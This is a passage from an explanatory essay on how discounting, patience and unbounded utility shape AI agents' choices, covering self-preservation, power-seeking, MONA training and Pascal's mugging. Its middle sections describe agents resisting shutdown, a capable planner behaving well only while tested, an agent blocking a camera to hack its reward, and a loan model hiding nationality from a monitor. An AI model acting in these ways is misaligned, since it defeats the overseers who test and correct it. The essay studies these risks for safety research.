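A patient agent will also make any finite sacrifice to reduce the risk if it doesn't know how large the risk is and can't rule out very low values. Suppose again that the risk is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1%, and that a repair would halve it. As Ord explains, the expected lifetime is infinite in such cases. The repair's expected benefit also grows without limit as the agent counts more steps, but only logarithmically. If the repair means giving up 10,000 units of value, the agent has to count about 10⁴⁶ steps before the expected benefit makes up for the sacrifice.

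Neither extreme suits a machine that does useful work. An owner who expects a pump to matter for decades wouldn't skip maintenance to save one step's output, but wouldn't sacrifice 99 pumps' worth of output to maintain it either, unless the longer life were worth that much. How much to sacrifice also depends on what the utilities measure. If they measure the water a town receives, and the town can install a new pump, the old pump's survival has little value. But if they measure only the water this particular pump delivers, there is no more utility once it breaks down. Much of an agent's reason to preserve itself therefore comes from tying its reward to its own operation, and that reason is stronger when the agent is more patient.

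### Double or nothing

Each round of the gamble multiplies the expected stake by 1.2. After 20 rounds the expected stake is 38 times the original, but the chance of having anything left is 0.6²⁰, or about 0.004%. An agent that wins all 20 rounds holds 1,048,576 times its original stake. An agent that never stops betting loses everything with probability 1, after 2.5 rounds on average.

This is the waiting case with chance added. One more round always raises the expected payoff, but playing forever yields nothing. Discounting at 0.99 doesn't help, because the expected discounted stake still grows by a factor of 1.188 per round. The agent stops only if δ is below 1/1.2, or about 0.833, which corresponds to an effective horizon of about six steps. With δ at 0.99, it would also refuse to play if each round took 19 steps or more, but because of the delay rather than the near certainty of ruin.

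A bound on utility stops the gambling too, though perhaps not soon. Suppose a stake of x has utility x/(x + 1,000), which never exceeds 1. The agent keeps playing while its stake is below 250. Starting from 1, it stops only after eight wins in a row, which happens with probability 1.7%. A designer who wants the agent to keep what it has needs a much lower bound or an explicit limit on the risk of ruin. The same pull towards large payoffs at small probabilities appears in single gambles.

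### Patience and power

The survival case suggests that a patient agent has more reason to protect itself and, likewise, to gather resources for later use. Wyeth and Hutter say AIXI would arguably seek power whatever rewards its creators gave it, even at their expense.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) formalized this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, proving that in decision processes with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. Patience makes an agent more likely to avoid shutdown in this small example. A robot can shut down for good, or spend one step in a corridor and then settle permanently in one of three rooms. Suppose the rewards for shutdown, the corridor and each room are independent random draws from the same distribution. An agent that counts only the next step's reward compares shutdown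 with the corridor, so it stays on half the time. An average-reward agent compares shutdown with the best of the three rooms, so it stays on three-quarters of the time.

Critics reply that designers don't choose rewards at random, and that trained networks needn't follow optimal policies. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts the assumption of randomness but still reaches a weaker conclusion than the usual argument. He finds that randomly chosen desires favour choices that protect those desires, leave less to chance and allow more choices later, but he finds no general bias towards self-preservation or acquiring resources. The corridor example partly supports this caution, because the robot stays on only to reach the rooms. If shutdown leads to as many good outcomes as staying on, the tendency to stay on disappears.

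So the theorem is weak evidence about what any particular trained system will pursue. The survival calculation relies on weaker assumptions, namely that the agent gains something by running and can influence how long it runs. Many designs meet both conditions.

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should control the resources needed to build them. Their main reason is that safety tests can't establish whether such an agent is safe. A capable agent that plans far ahead may notice that it is being tested and behave well until the test is over. An agent with a short horizon has much less to gain from this, since it would have to give something up now for a benefit that comes too late to count.

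However, a limit on horizons must specify a unit of time. At δ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, which is about a paragraph if a step is one token of text and over three months if a step is a day. A regulator would have to examine how distant a consequence can be and still affect the agent's choices.

### Training for the short term

Developers can shorten an agent's horizon without making all of its behaviour short-sighted. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that does this, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, whereas MONA credits it only with its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. This amounts to setting δ to 0. The overseer must judge the action without seeing how it turns out.

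MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers would reject. In one test, the agent is supposed to push a single box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera can push in a second box and be rewarded twice. Blocking the camera brings no immediate reward, so only an agent that counts later rewards has a reason to do it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the released training data for this test, ordinary training led to hacking 91.5% of the time and to the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

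Farquhar and colleagues also trained a language model to judge loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. In the training data, nationality always predicted the right answer, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances in a more doubtful tone for some nationalities, then used the tone to decide. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't catch this. Under MONA, the model didn't learn to do this, because the rewriting step received no reward for the later decision.

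The method works only if the overseer's approval doesn't depend on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made from the rewritten text, the hacking returned. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as flattering a user. It removes an incentive that training would otherwise create, but a model may have acquired long-term aims in some other way. It also rules out good plans that no overseer would have recognised, like the move that made AlphaGo famous. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for present systems because they think the risks from those systems are still limited.

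Heath tested the more realistic case in which the overseer is a trained model. The best version showed no hacking, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that rarely did the task may also have had too little training to discover the hack, so the result is poor evidence that learned approval is safe.

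MONA would change the agent's behaviour in the survival and sacrifice cases. The agent would do maintenance only if the overseer approved, and it would sacrifice nothing for its own later rewards. But the overseer would still have to decide whether a permanent gain of 0.01 is worth giving up a million now, so the problem of comparing endless futures moves from the agent to the people or models overseeing it.

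### The time preferences of language models

Nobody gives a language model a discount factor for money or welfare, but it will still answer when asked whether to take $1,000 now or $1,500 in a year. Researchers have used such questions to estimate how steeply models discount, but their results conflict.

*LLM economicus?* (2024) offered models sums of up to $1,000 at delays from one month to 50 years and fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which a sum x after a delay d is worth x/(1 + kd). Every model discounted more steeply than people do. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard 27-question test and found that their models discounted less steeply than people, with a k below 0.005 per day against about 0.013. At those rates, $1,000 in a year is worth at least $354 to the models and about $174 to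 a person. The two studies used different models and different delays, so the change may be due as much to the questions as to progress in AI.

The shape of the discount curve matters as well as its steepness, because an agent that discounts hyperbolically can reverse its own plans. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, it estimated the sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, while an exponential one fitted them badly, and across models the hyperbolic fit improved with scale. The paper concludes that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but this doesn't follow from the shape alone, because a hyperbolic curve with a large discount parameter k can still give next year very little weight. The analysis also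 left out models whose answers produced no consistent curve.

Such models may be common. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the delay and the size of the bonus for waiting, and found that most models' choices didn't follow the regular pattern that any sensible discounting would produce. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) tested 12 models on choices such as 19 cents soon or 20 cents in four weeks, and told them to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. The largest possible shift in the estimated discount factor was 0.33, from 0.62 to 0.95, and only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to that. GPT-4o became less patient when told to think of the future, while two other models gave the same answer whatever the instructions.

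Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models respect a deadline. They offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and said that only results within one to five years counted, so the larger sum would arrive too late. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, still chose it about half the time, depending mainly on which option came first. Of 30 models, only leading commercial ones, including the Claude models and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a simple shortcut that failed at longer horizons.

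The same researchers could shift Qwen3-4B's preference directly by adding a direction associated with long-term answers to the model's internal activations. This multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, but stronger interventions damaged the quality of the model's text. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) sets out a harder test of the same technique, in which a direction learned from verbal answers has to change a model's advice about dollar amounts and delays.

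All these studies measure preferences about money, not utility. Someone who can earn more than 1% interest should prefer $1,000 now to $1,010 in a year even if they care equally about both years, so a positive discount rate for dollars is compatible with a rate of zero for welfare. The longest delay was 50 years, so the studies don't show how a model would treat a loss that lasts forever.

It is also doubtful that the answers predict how a model acts. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) used standard questionnaires to estimate models' concern for their own payoff, other players, equality and the environment. The models then played games in which these aims conflicted. The questionnaire estimates didn't consistently predict play, but estimates from one game helped predict choices in another.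 Although the questionnaires didn't cover delay, a developer who wants to know an agent's horizon would probably learn more by giving it long tasks, with chances to sacrifice, wait or protect itself, than by asking it about dollars.

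## Tiny chances of enormous or infinite payoffs

Suppose an agent must choose between 100 units of utility now and a one-in-a-trillion chance of an extra 0.001 units at every step forever. With a discount factor of δ = 0.99, the endless gain is worth 0.001/(1 − δ) = 0.1, so the gamble is worth 10⁻¹³ and the agent takes the 100 units. The undiscounted rules all favour the gamble if the agent uses the expected reward at each step.

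| Rule | 100 now | The gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting at δ = 0.99 | 100 | 10⁻¹³ | 100 now |
| Overtaking and catching-up | total of 100 at every step | expected total of 10⁻¹⁵ × T at step T | gamble |
| Limit-discounted utilitarianism | 100 | 10⁻¹⁵/(1 − δ), which grows without limit as δ → 1 | gamble |
| Average reward | 0 | 10⁻¹⁵ | gamble |
| Hyperreal values | 100 | 10⁻¹⁵ω | gamble |

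The gamble's expected total takes 10¹⁷ steps to reach the sure amount of 100, or about 3.2 billion years if a step is a second. If the sure amount is a million instead, the gamble takes 10²¹ steps to catch up, but none of the choices change. With the sure amount at 100, a discounting agent prefers the gamble only if 1 − δ is below 10⁻¹⁷.

The robot described earlier, whose risk of breakdown per step is unknown but between 0 and 1%, would also prefer the gamble, because its expected lifetime is infinite. But the gamble's expected payoff reaches 100 only once the robot counts so many steps that the number of steps is about 434 trillion digits long.

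### Infinite prizes

The prize in Pascal's wager is infinite, so under ordinary infinity any chance of winning it, however small, has an expected value of +∞. The philosopher Alan Hájek pointed out in 2003 that a one-in-a-million chance of getting to take the wager is then as good as the wager itself. Ord replies that this result comes from the number system, not the wager. In the hyperreals, a probability p of a prize worth kω has an expected value of pkω, which depends on both the probability and the size of the prize.

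| Offer | Ordinary expected total | Hyperreal expected total |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1,...) for certain | +∞ | ω |
| a 1 in 1,000 chance of (2,2,2,...) | +∞ | 0.002ω |
| a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of (1,1,1,...) | +∞ | 0.000001ω |
| 1 at square-numbered steps, for certain | +∞ | √ω, rounded down |
| a 1 in 1,000,000,000,000 chance of (1,3,5,...) | +∞ | 10⁻¹²ω² |

With hyperreal totals, an agent can also weigh promises against threats. If an act brings a chance p of (1,1,1,...) and a chance q of (−1,−1,−1,...), its ordinary expected total is undefined, but its hyperreal expected total is (p − q)ω.

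Some infinite payoffs are much smaller than others. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1979 that life could last forever on a finite supply of energy by hibernating for exponentially longer periods between bouts of activity. Ord estimates that such a future may be worth only about log ω. If so, a one-in-a-trillion chance of constant flourishing forever would be better than a guarantee of Dyson's future.

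Ord acknowledges that his theory is still fanatical. Any chance of ω beats 100. Any chance of ω² beats any guaranteed multiple of ω, so the last row of the table beats all the others. Finite benefits matter only when the infinite parts of two options' expected totals are exactly equal. A machine that estimates probabilities from data would almost never find an exact tie, so it would almost never have a reason to take the 100.

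### Finite but enormous prizes

Eliezer Yudkowsky described a finite version of the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill a vast number of people if refused. Even a vast number can have a short description. In a notation that uses arrows for repeated operations, 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers of 3 about 7.6 trillion levels high.

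This matters for an agent that uses Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor in which the prior probability of a hypothesis roughly halves with each extra bit in the program that describes it. If an extra arrow adds ten bits to the program, it lowers the probability by a factor of about a thousand but raises the number of victims from 7.6 trillion to a number too large to write out in digits.

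In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The mugger insists that these powers are "strictly finite" and that the magic will happen tomorrow. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger asks for a pint in a pub and, instead of claiming magical powers, appeals to the tiny but realistic chance that an everyday act affects humanity's long-term future.

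Discounting alone doesn't protect an agent from a mugger. If the whole reward arrives at the next step, a δ of 0.99 reduces its value by 1%. If it arrives after 1,000 steps, the mugger can make up for the delay by promising about 23,000 times as much.

A cap on the reward per step isn't enough either, because the mugger can promise more steps. But a cap and discounting together limit the total value he can promise. With rewards of at most 1 and a δ of 0.99, a one-in-a-trillion chance of the best possible future is worth at most 10⁻¹⁰. With one step per day, Bostrom's 1,000 quadrillion happy days are worth no more than 100 days now.

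### Why the expected utility may not exist

An agent with unbounded utility could still resist the mugger if its probability for each promise fell faster than the promise grew. Peter de Blanc proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) that probabilities can't fall that fast for every hypothesis if the agent takes all computable hypotheses seriously.

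His agent has tried finitely many inputs on an unknown environment and is considering a new one. It treats every computable function that fits the results so far as a hypothesis with positive probability, and its utility depends on the output. Some program must be able to calculate a positive lower bound on each hypothesis's probability, as it can for Solomonoff's prior. The utility function must also be at least as large in absolute value as some unbounded computable function. This holds for every unbounded computable utility function.

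1. Number all the programs, and let B(x) be the largest output that any program from 0 to x gives on the new input. No computable function F can always stay above B. If one did, we could write a program that finds its own number, p, and outputs F(p). But B(p) would then be at least F(p), which is a contradiction. A small extension of this argument shows that B exceeds every computable function at infinitely many values of x.
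2. For each program n that gives an output, construct a hypothesis that repeats all the data so far. On the new input, it returns the first outcome whose utility is sure to be at least as large in size as program n's output.
3. This construction is mechanical, so we can compute a lower bound on the probability of each new hypothesis. Let q(x) be 1 divided by the smallest of these bounds for programs 0 to x, rounded up. Since q is computable, B(x) is at least q(x) for infinitely many x.
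4. For each such x, take the program that gave the output B(x). The hypothesis built from it has a utility of at least B(x) in size and a probability of at least 1/q(x). It therefore contributes at least 1, in size, to the expected utility.
5. A sum with infinitely many terms of size 1 or more can't converge, so the new input has no finite expected utility.

No mugger has to appear for this to happen, because the troublesome hypotheses are already in the agent's prior.

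*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to agents like AIXI, which act repeatedly and whose utility depends on their whole endless sequence of perceptions. Suppose a program can compute minimum utilities from finite beginnings of such sequences, and that these minimums have no upper limit. Then the expected utility of every policy is either +∞ or undefined. If the program can also compute maximums with no lower limit, every policy's expected utility is undefined. More experience doesn't change this as long as unlimited utility is still possible.

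This also applies to an agent with δ = 0.99 if its rewards are never negative and have no upper limit. The possible rewards at the next step alone make every policy's expected utility infinite. If the rewards are bounded, the agent's expected utility always exists.

De Blanc lists four ways out:

- The agent's utility could depend on something other than its perceptions. He considers his assumption that it depends only on them perhaps the most questionable in the paper, since it resembles caring about the sight of one's family rather than about the family. Without it, the theorem no longer applies, but a similar one might.
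- The utility function could be uncomputable. For example, the length of the shortest program that prints a sequence is unbounded but has a finite expected value. A machine couldn't calculate this utility.
- The agent could consider fewer hypotheses. Its designer would then have to exclude some computable worlds before seeing any evidence.
- The utility function could be bounded, which de Blanc suggests may be the simplest approach.

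The economist Robin Hanson suggested changing the prior instead. Few people can be in a position to decide the fate of N others, so an agent should assign a prior probability of roughly 1/N to being one of them. The expected payoff then no longer grows with N. But Yudkowsky noted that such an agent would have to reject a theory on which it could affect vast numbers of people, even given overwhelming evidence for that theory.

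### The case for fanaticism

Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) argues that refusing these gambles has worse implications than accepting them.

One argument proceeds by small steps. Saving ten billion people with probability 0.999999 seems better than saving one person for certain. Reducing the probability by the same factor again seems worthwhile if the number of people saved rises enough, and so on. After about 27.6 million steps, the probability is below one in a trillion. If every step is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than saving one person for certain.

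The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas present the problem of tiny chances of enormous payoffs as a choice between timidity and recklessness. A timid agent will, at some point, refuse a slightly lower probability of winning no matter how much the prize grows. A reckless agent always accepts a slightly lower probability if the prize grows enough, which makes it fanatical. An agent can avoid both only by giving up transitivity.

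Wilkinson grants that timidity may seem a minor drawback, so he describes its further problems. An agent might have the bounded utility function from the double-or-nothing case, x/(x + 1,000), where x is now the total number of lives saved. It would prefer a coin toss for 300 lives (expected utility 0.115) to 100 lives for certain (0.091). But it would prefer 10,000 lives for certain (0.909) to a coin toss for 30,000 (0.484). Multiplying the numbers of lives by 100 reverses its preference, although each life is supposed to count the same.

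An agent that rejects fanaticism can avoid such reversals, but only by being extremely sensitive to probability. There must then be two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that no prize at the lower probability is better than even a tiny gain at the higher one.

Events that the agent can't affect may also change its choice. Suppose x includes all the value in history, and a million units of it arose in ancient Egypt. The agent that refused the coin toss for 30,000 now accepts it, because the curve is almost straight over such a short stretch. It would therefore need to know how much value arose in ancient Egypt before deciding whom to rescue. A designer could count only the value that arises after the machine is switched on, but the value the machine has already produced would then have the same effect.

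Wilkinson's final argument applies even if known past events make no difference. Suppose the agent is very uncertain how much value there was in the ancient Indus Valley. A sure gain of 100 lifts the world's total above a given level only if the rest of the total lies within 100 units below that level. An enormous prize with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being won can lift the total from much further below. If the uncertainty is spread widely enough, then for every level, the gamble gives a better chance of exceeding it than the sure gain does, and the agent should prefer the gamble. If the uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, a common distribution with heavy tails, a spread of 10¹⁴ units is enough.

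Yet an agent that rejects fanaticism would judge the gamble no better than the sure 100 once research revealed the value, whatever that value was. It must therefore prefer the gamble now, while knowing that doing the research would change its mind.

### Why the arguments are inconclusive

Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, finds that the principles behind this last argument contradict each other. One is that an option is no better than another overall if it is no better given every possible answer to some question. A fanatical agent violates this principle too, because whatever prize it learns a St Petersburg ticket has won, it prefers a slightly worse ticket whose prize is still unknown. This principle and the principle that better prizes at the same probabilities make a better gamble therefore together imply that fanaticism is false.

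Russell raises a similar problem for an argument by Beckstead and Thomas. Suppose one option gives a 90% chance of a million happy lives, and another gives a 1% chance of 1,000, in cases where the first would fail. The first is clearly better. Suppose also that 1,000 happy people live in a distant galaxy in exactly the cases where the first option would succeed, whichever option the agent chooses. Counting everyone, the first option gives a 90% chance of 1,001,000 lives and the second a 91% chance of 1,000. If distant lives shouldn't affect the choice, the agent has to accept a slightly lower chance of many more lives. The same reasoning applies to other small drops in probability, so it rules out timidity.

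But the principle that distant lives never matter leads to a contradiction. Russell adapts the St Petersburg example of Seidenfeld and colleagues so that the prizes are happy lives. Two tickets are each worse than a third, but together they always produce exactly as many happy lives as two copies of the third. The principle implies that the two copies are better, even though the result is identical.

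If we restrict the principle to gambles with finitely many outcomes, it is consistent and still supports fanaticism. Russell asks, but does not answer, why someone who accepts the restricted principle should reject the general one, since the same intuition supports both.

Russell also gives a new argument, using only a finite version of the principle about questions and some further assumptions, that an agent must be fanatical about gains or about losses. Suppose the utility of n happy lives is −2⁻ⁿ, which never rises above 0. If a fixed background never affects its choices, the agent must use the same curve for negative n, where it falls without limit. A sure loss of 10 has a utility of −1,024, while a one-in-a-trillion risk of losing 50 has an expected utility of about −1,127. The agent therefore accepts the sure loss to avoid the tiny risk. Someone could exploit this agent with threats,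 though promises would have little effect on it.

Russell finds neither of the two original arguments persuasive and doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true.

Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, appeals to fairness to the people at risk. A rescue boat can head for a small island, where it is certain to save one person, or a large island, where it has a one-in-three chance of saving four. Suppose that nobody knows who is where and that each of the five is equally likely to be the person on the small island. Each then has a 3/15 chance of survival if the boat goes to the small island and a 4/15 chance if it goes to the large one. Heading for the large island is therefore better for everyone, and it shouldn't matter who the captain saves. By the same calculation, the large island gives everyone a better chance at any positive probability of success, if enough people are there.

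This argument also runs into trouble when there are infinitely many possibilities. Kowalczyk describes an endless row of people and two ways of helping them. Both save one person with probability 1/3, two with probability 2/9, four with probability 4/27 and so on. The first saves people starting from the front of the row, while the other saves person 2, or persons 3 and 4, or persons 5 to 8, and so on. The first gives every person a higher chance of survival, so it should be better. But both have the same probability of saving any given number of people, so they should be equally good if it doesn't matter who is saved.

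### A gamble that is better than itself

Prizes of unlimited size can make an agent's preferences inconsistent, even without numerical utilities. Suppose the prizes are worth 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, and the agent would always rather toss a coin for the next prize or nothing than take the current prize for certain. Consider a gamble with a 1/2 chance of nothing, a 1/4 chance of 1, a 1/8 chance of 3, a 1/16 chance of 9 and so on.

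We can now improve every outcome by replacing a payoff of 0 with a coin toss between 0 and 1, a payoff of 1 with a coin toss between 0 and 3, a payoff of 3 with a coin toss between 0 and 9, and so on. In the new gamble, the chance of 0 is half of (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...), or 1/2. The chance of 1 is half of 1/2, or 1/4, and the chance of 3 is half of 1/4, or 1/8. The new gamble is identical to the old one, even though we replaced every outcome with something better.

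The agent could avoid this problem by denying that improving every part of a gamble improves the whole. But if losses are also unlimited, it must give up an even more basic principle. Suppose the outcomes are +1, −3, +9, −27, ..., with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, .... If we group the outcomes into consecutive pairs, every group has a negative expected value. If we leave the first outcome on its own and pair the rest in order, every group has a positive one. An agent that judges these groups by expected value, and holds that a mixture of bad gambles is bad and a mixture of good gambles is good, must rank this gamble both worse and better than getting nothing.

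One response is to consider only gambles with finitely many outcomes. This removes both contradictions, but if a machine gives some probability to every computable world, each of its actions already has infinitely many possible outcomes.

### What each way out costs

A bound on utility removes these contradictions, but the designer has to choose the bound. If utility is x/(x + K), the agent prefers a sure 100 to a one-in-a-trillion chance of any prize, however large, only if K is below about 10¹⁴. With a higher K, the agent still takes the gamble if the prize is large enough.

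A low K makes the agent very cautious once it has a lot to lose. With K = 1,000 and a total of 10¹² secure, it would refuse a gamble to double that total if the risk of losing everything were more than 1 in 2 billion.

Bounding the total also brings back the problem with adding up infinite streams, because (1,1,1,...) and (2,2,2,...) both reach the maximum utility of 1 and so tie. If we instead cap the reward at each step and discount, the two streams get different values, but we neglect the distant future.

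Average reward also keeps them separate. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does their average, and an agent maximizing it won't give up a sure permanent gain of 0.001 for a one-in-a-trillion chance of anything. The agent accepts the gamble at the start of this section only because it places no value on a one-off payoff of 100.

An agent could also ignore probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a billion. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* suggests that very small probabilities may violate a hidden assumption of expected utility theory, but acknowledges that any definition of "small enough" remains somewhat arbitrary. The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that no agent can calculate probabilities with unlimited precision, so we must let agents treat some tiny ones as zero. Wilkinson replies that the threshold would also need a margin of error, so an agent that may ignore anything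 below one in a billion may also ignore anything below two in a billion, then three, and eventually every probability.

Wilkinson also distrusts the intuition that supports a threshold, because people apply it to probabilities that plainly matter. In one experiment, subjects wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

Ignoring outcomes below a probability threshold is especially dangerous for a machine that acts many times. If the machine ignores a one-in-ten-billion risk of disaster at each step, the chance of disaster over 100 billion steps is 99.995%. The machine also has no reason to accept a safety measure with no drawbacks if the measure matters only in an ignored case. The result also depends on how finely the designer divides the possibilities, since in a lottery with a trillion equally likely outcomes, every outcome falls below the threshold.

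Wilkinson would accept the gamble. He points out that a policy of maximising expected value can produce good results overall when many agents follow it, even if each of them will probably fail. This argument may not help a machine, even one with many copies. If a billion copies each take an independent one-in-a-trillion gamble, the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 0.1%. If success depends on one fact about the universe, the copies all succeed or fail together, so extra copies don't raise the chance of success.

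A fanatical agent's choices also depend most on tiny probabilities, which are the ones it estimates least reliably. Kowalczyk imagines an expert who reports a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, which would save 1.25 lives on average. If the estimate may be off by 1 in 100 quadrillion, the true average could be between 0.25 and 2.25, so it is unclear whether the gamble beats saving one life for certain. Kowalczyk concludes that we can reasonably doubt particular fanatical gambles even if fanaticism is true. A designer has the same problem with a machine's estimates, because checking whether one-in-a-trillion events happen as often as the machine predicts would take trillions of trials.

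### Permission to refuse

Ord's best guess is that the way to avoid fanaticism is to limit how demanding morality can be, rather than to revise the values of the options. On this view, the gamble may be better, and someone who takes it may deserve praise, but choosing the lesser good is sometimes permissible.

Permission to choose another option makes no difference to a machine that always chooses the one with the highest value, so the designer has to change how the machine chooses. For example, it could maximise value only among plans in which the people it serves lose no more than a fixed amount. With a limit of 50 units, it would refuse to give up the 100 units. The limit would have to apply to the total given up across all its choices, or a mugger could get the 100 units by asking for 1 unit a hundred times.

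The usual reason for such limits also applies less directly to a machine. We let people refuse extreme sacrifices partly because they have their own lives to lead. If a machine has no interests of its own, the 100 units it gives up belong to its users. The reason for a limit is then that a machine shouldn't risk other people's welfare on a remote chance without their consent, which applies whether or not the gamble is better.
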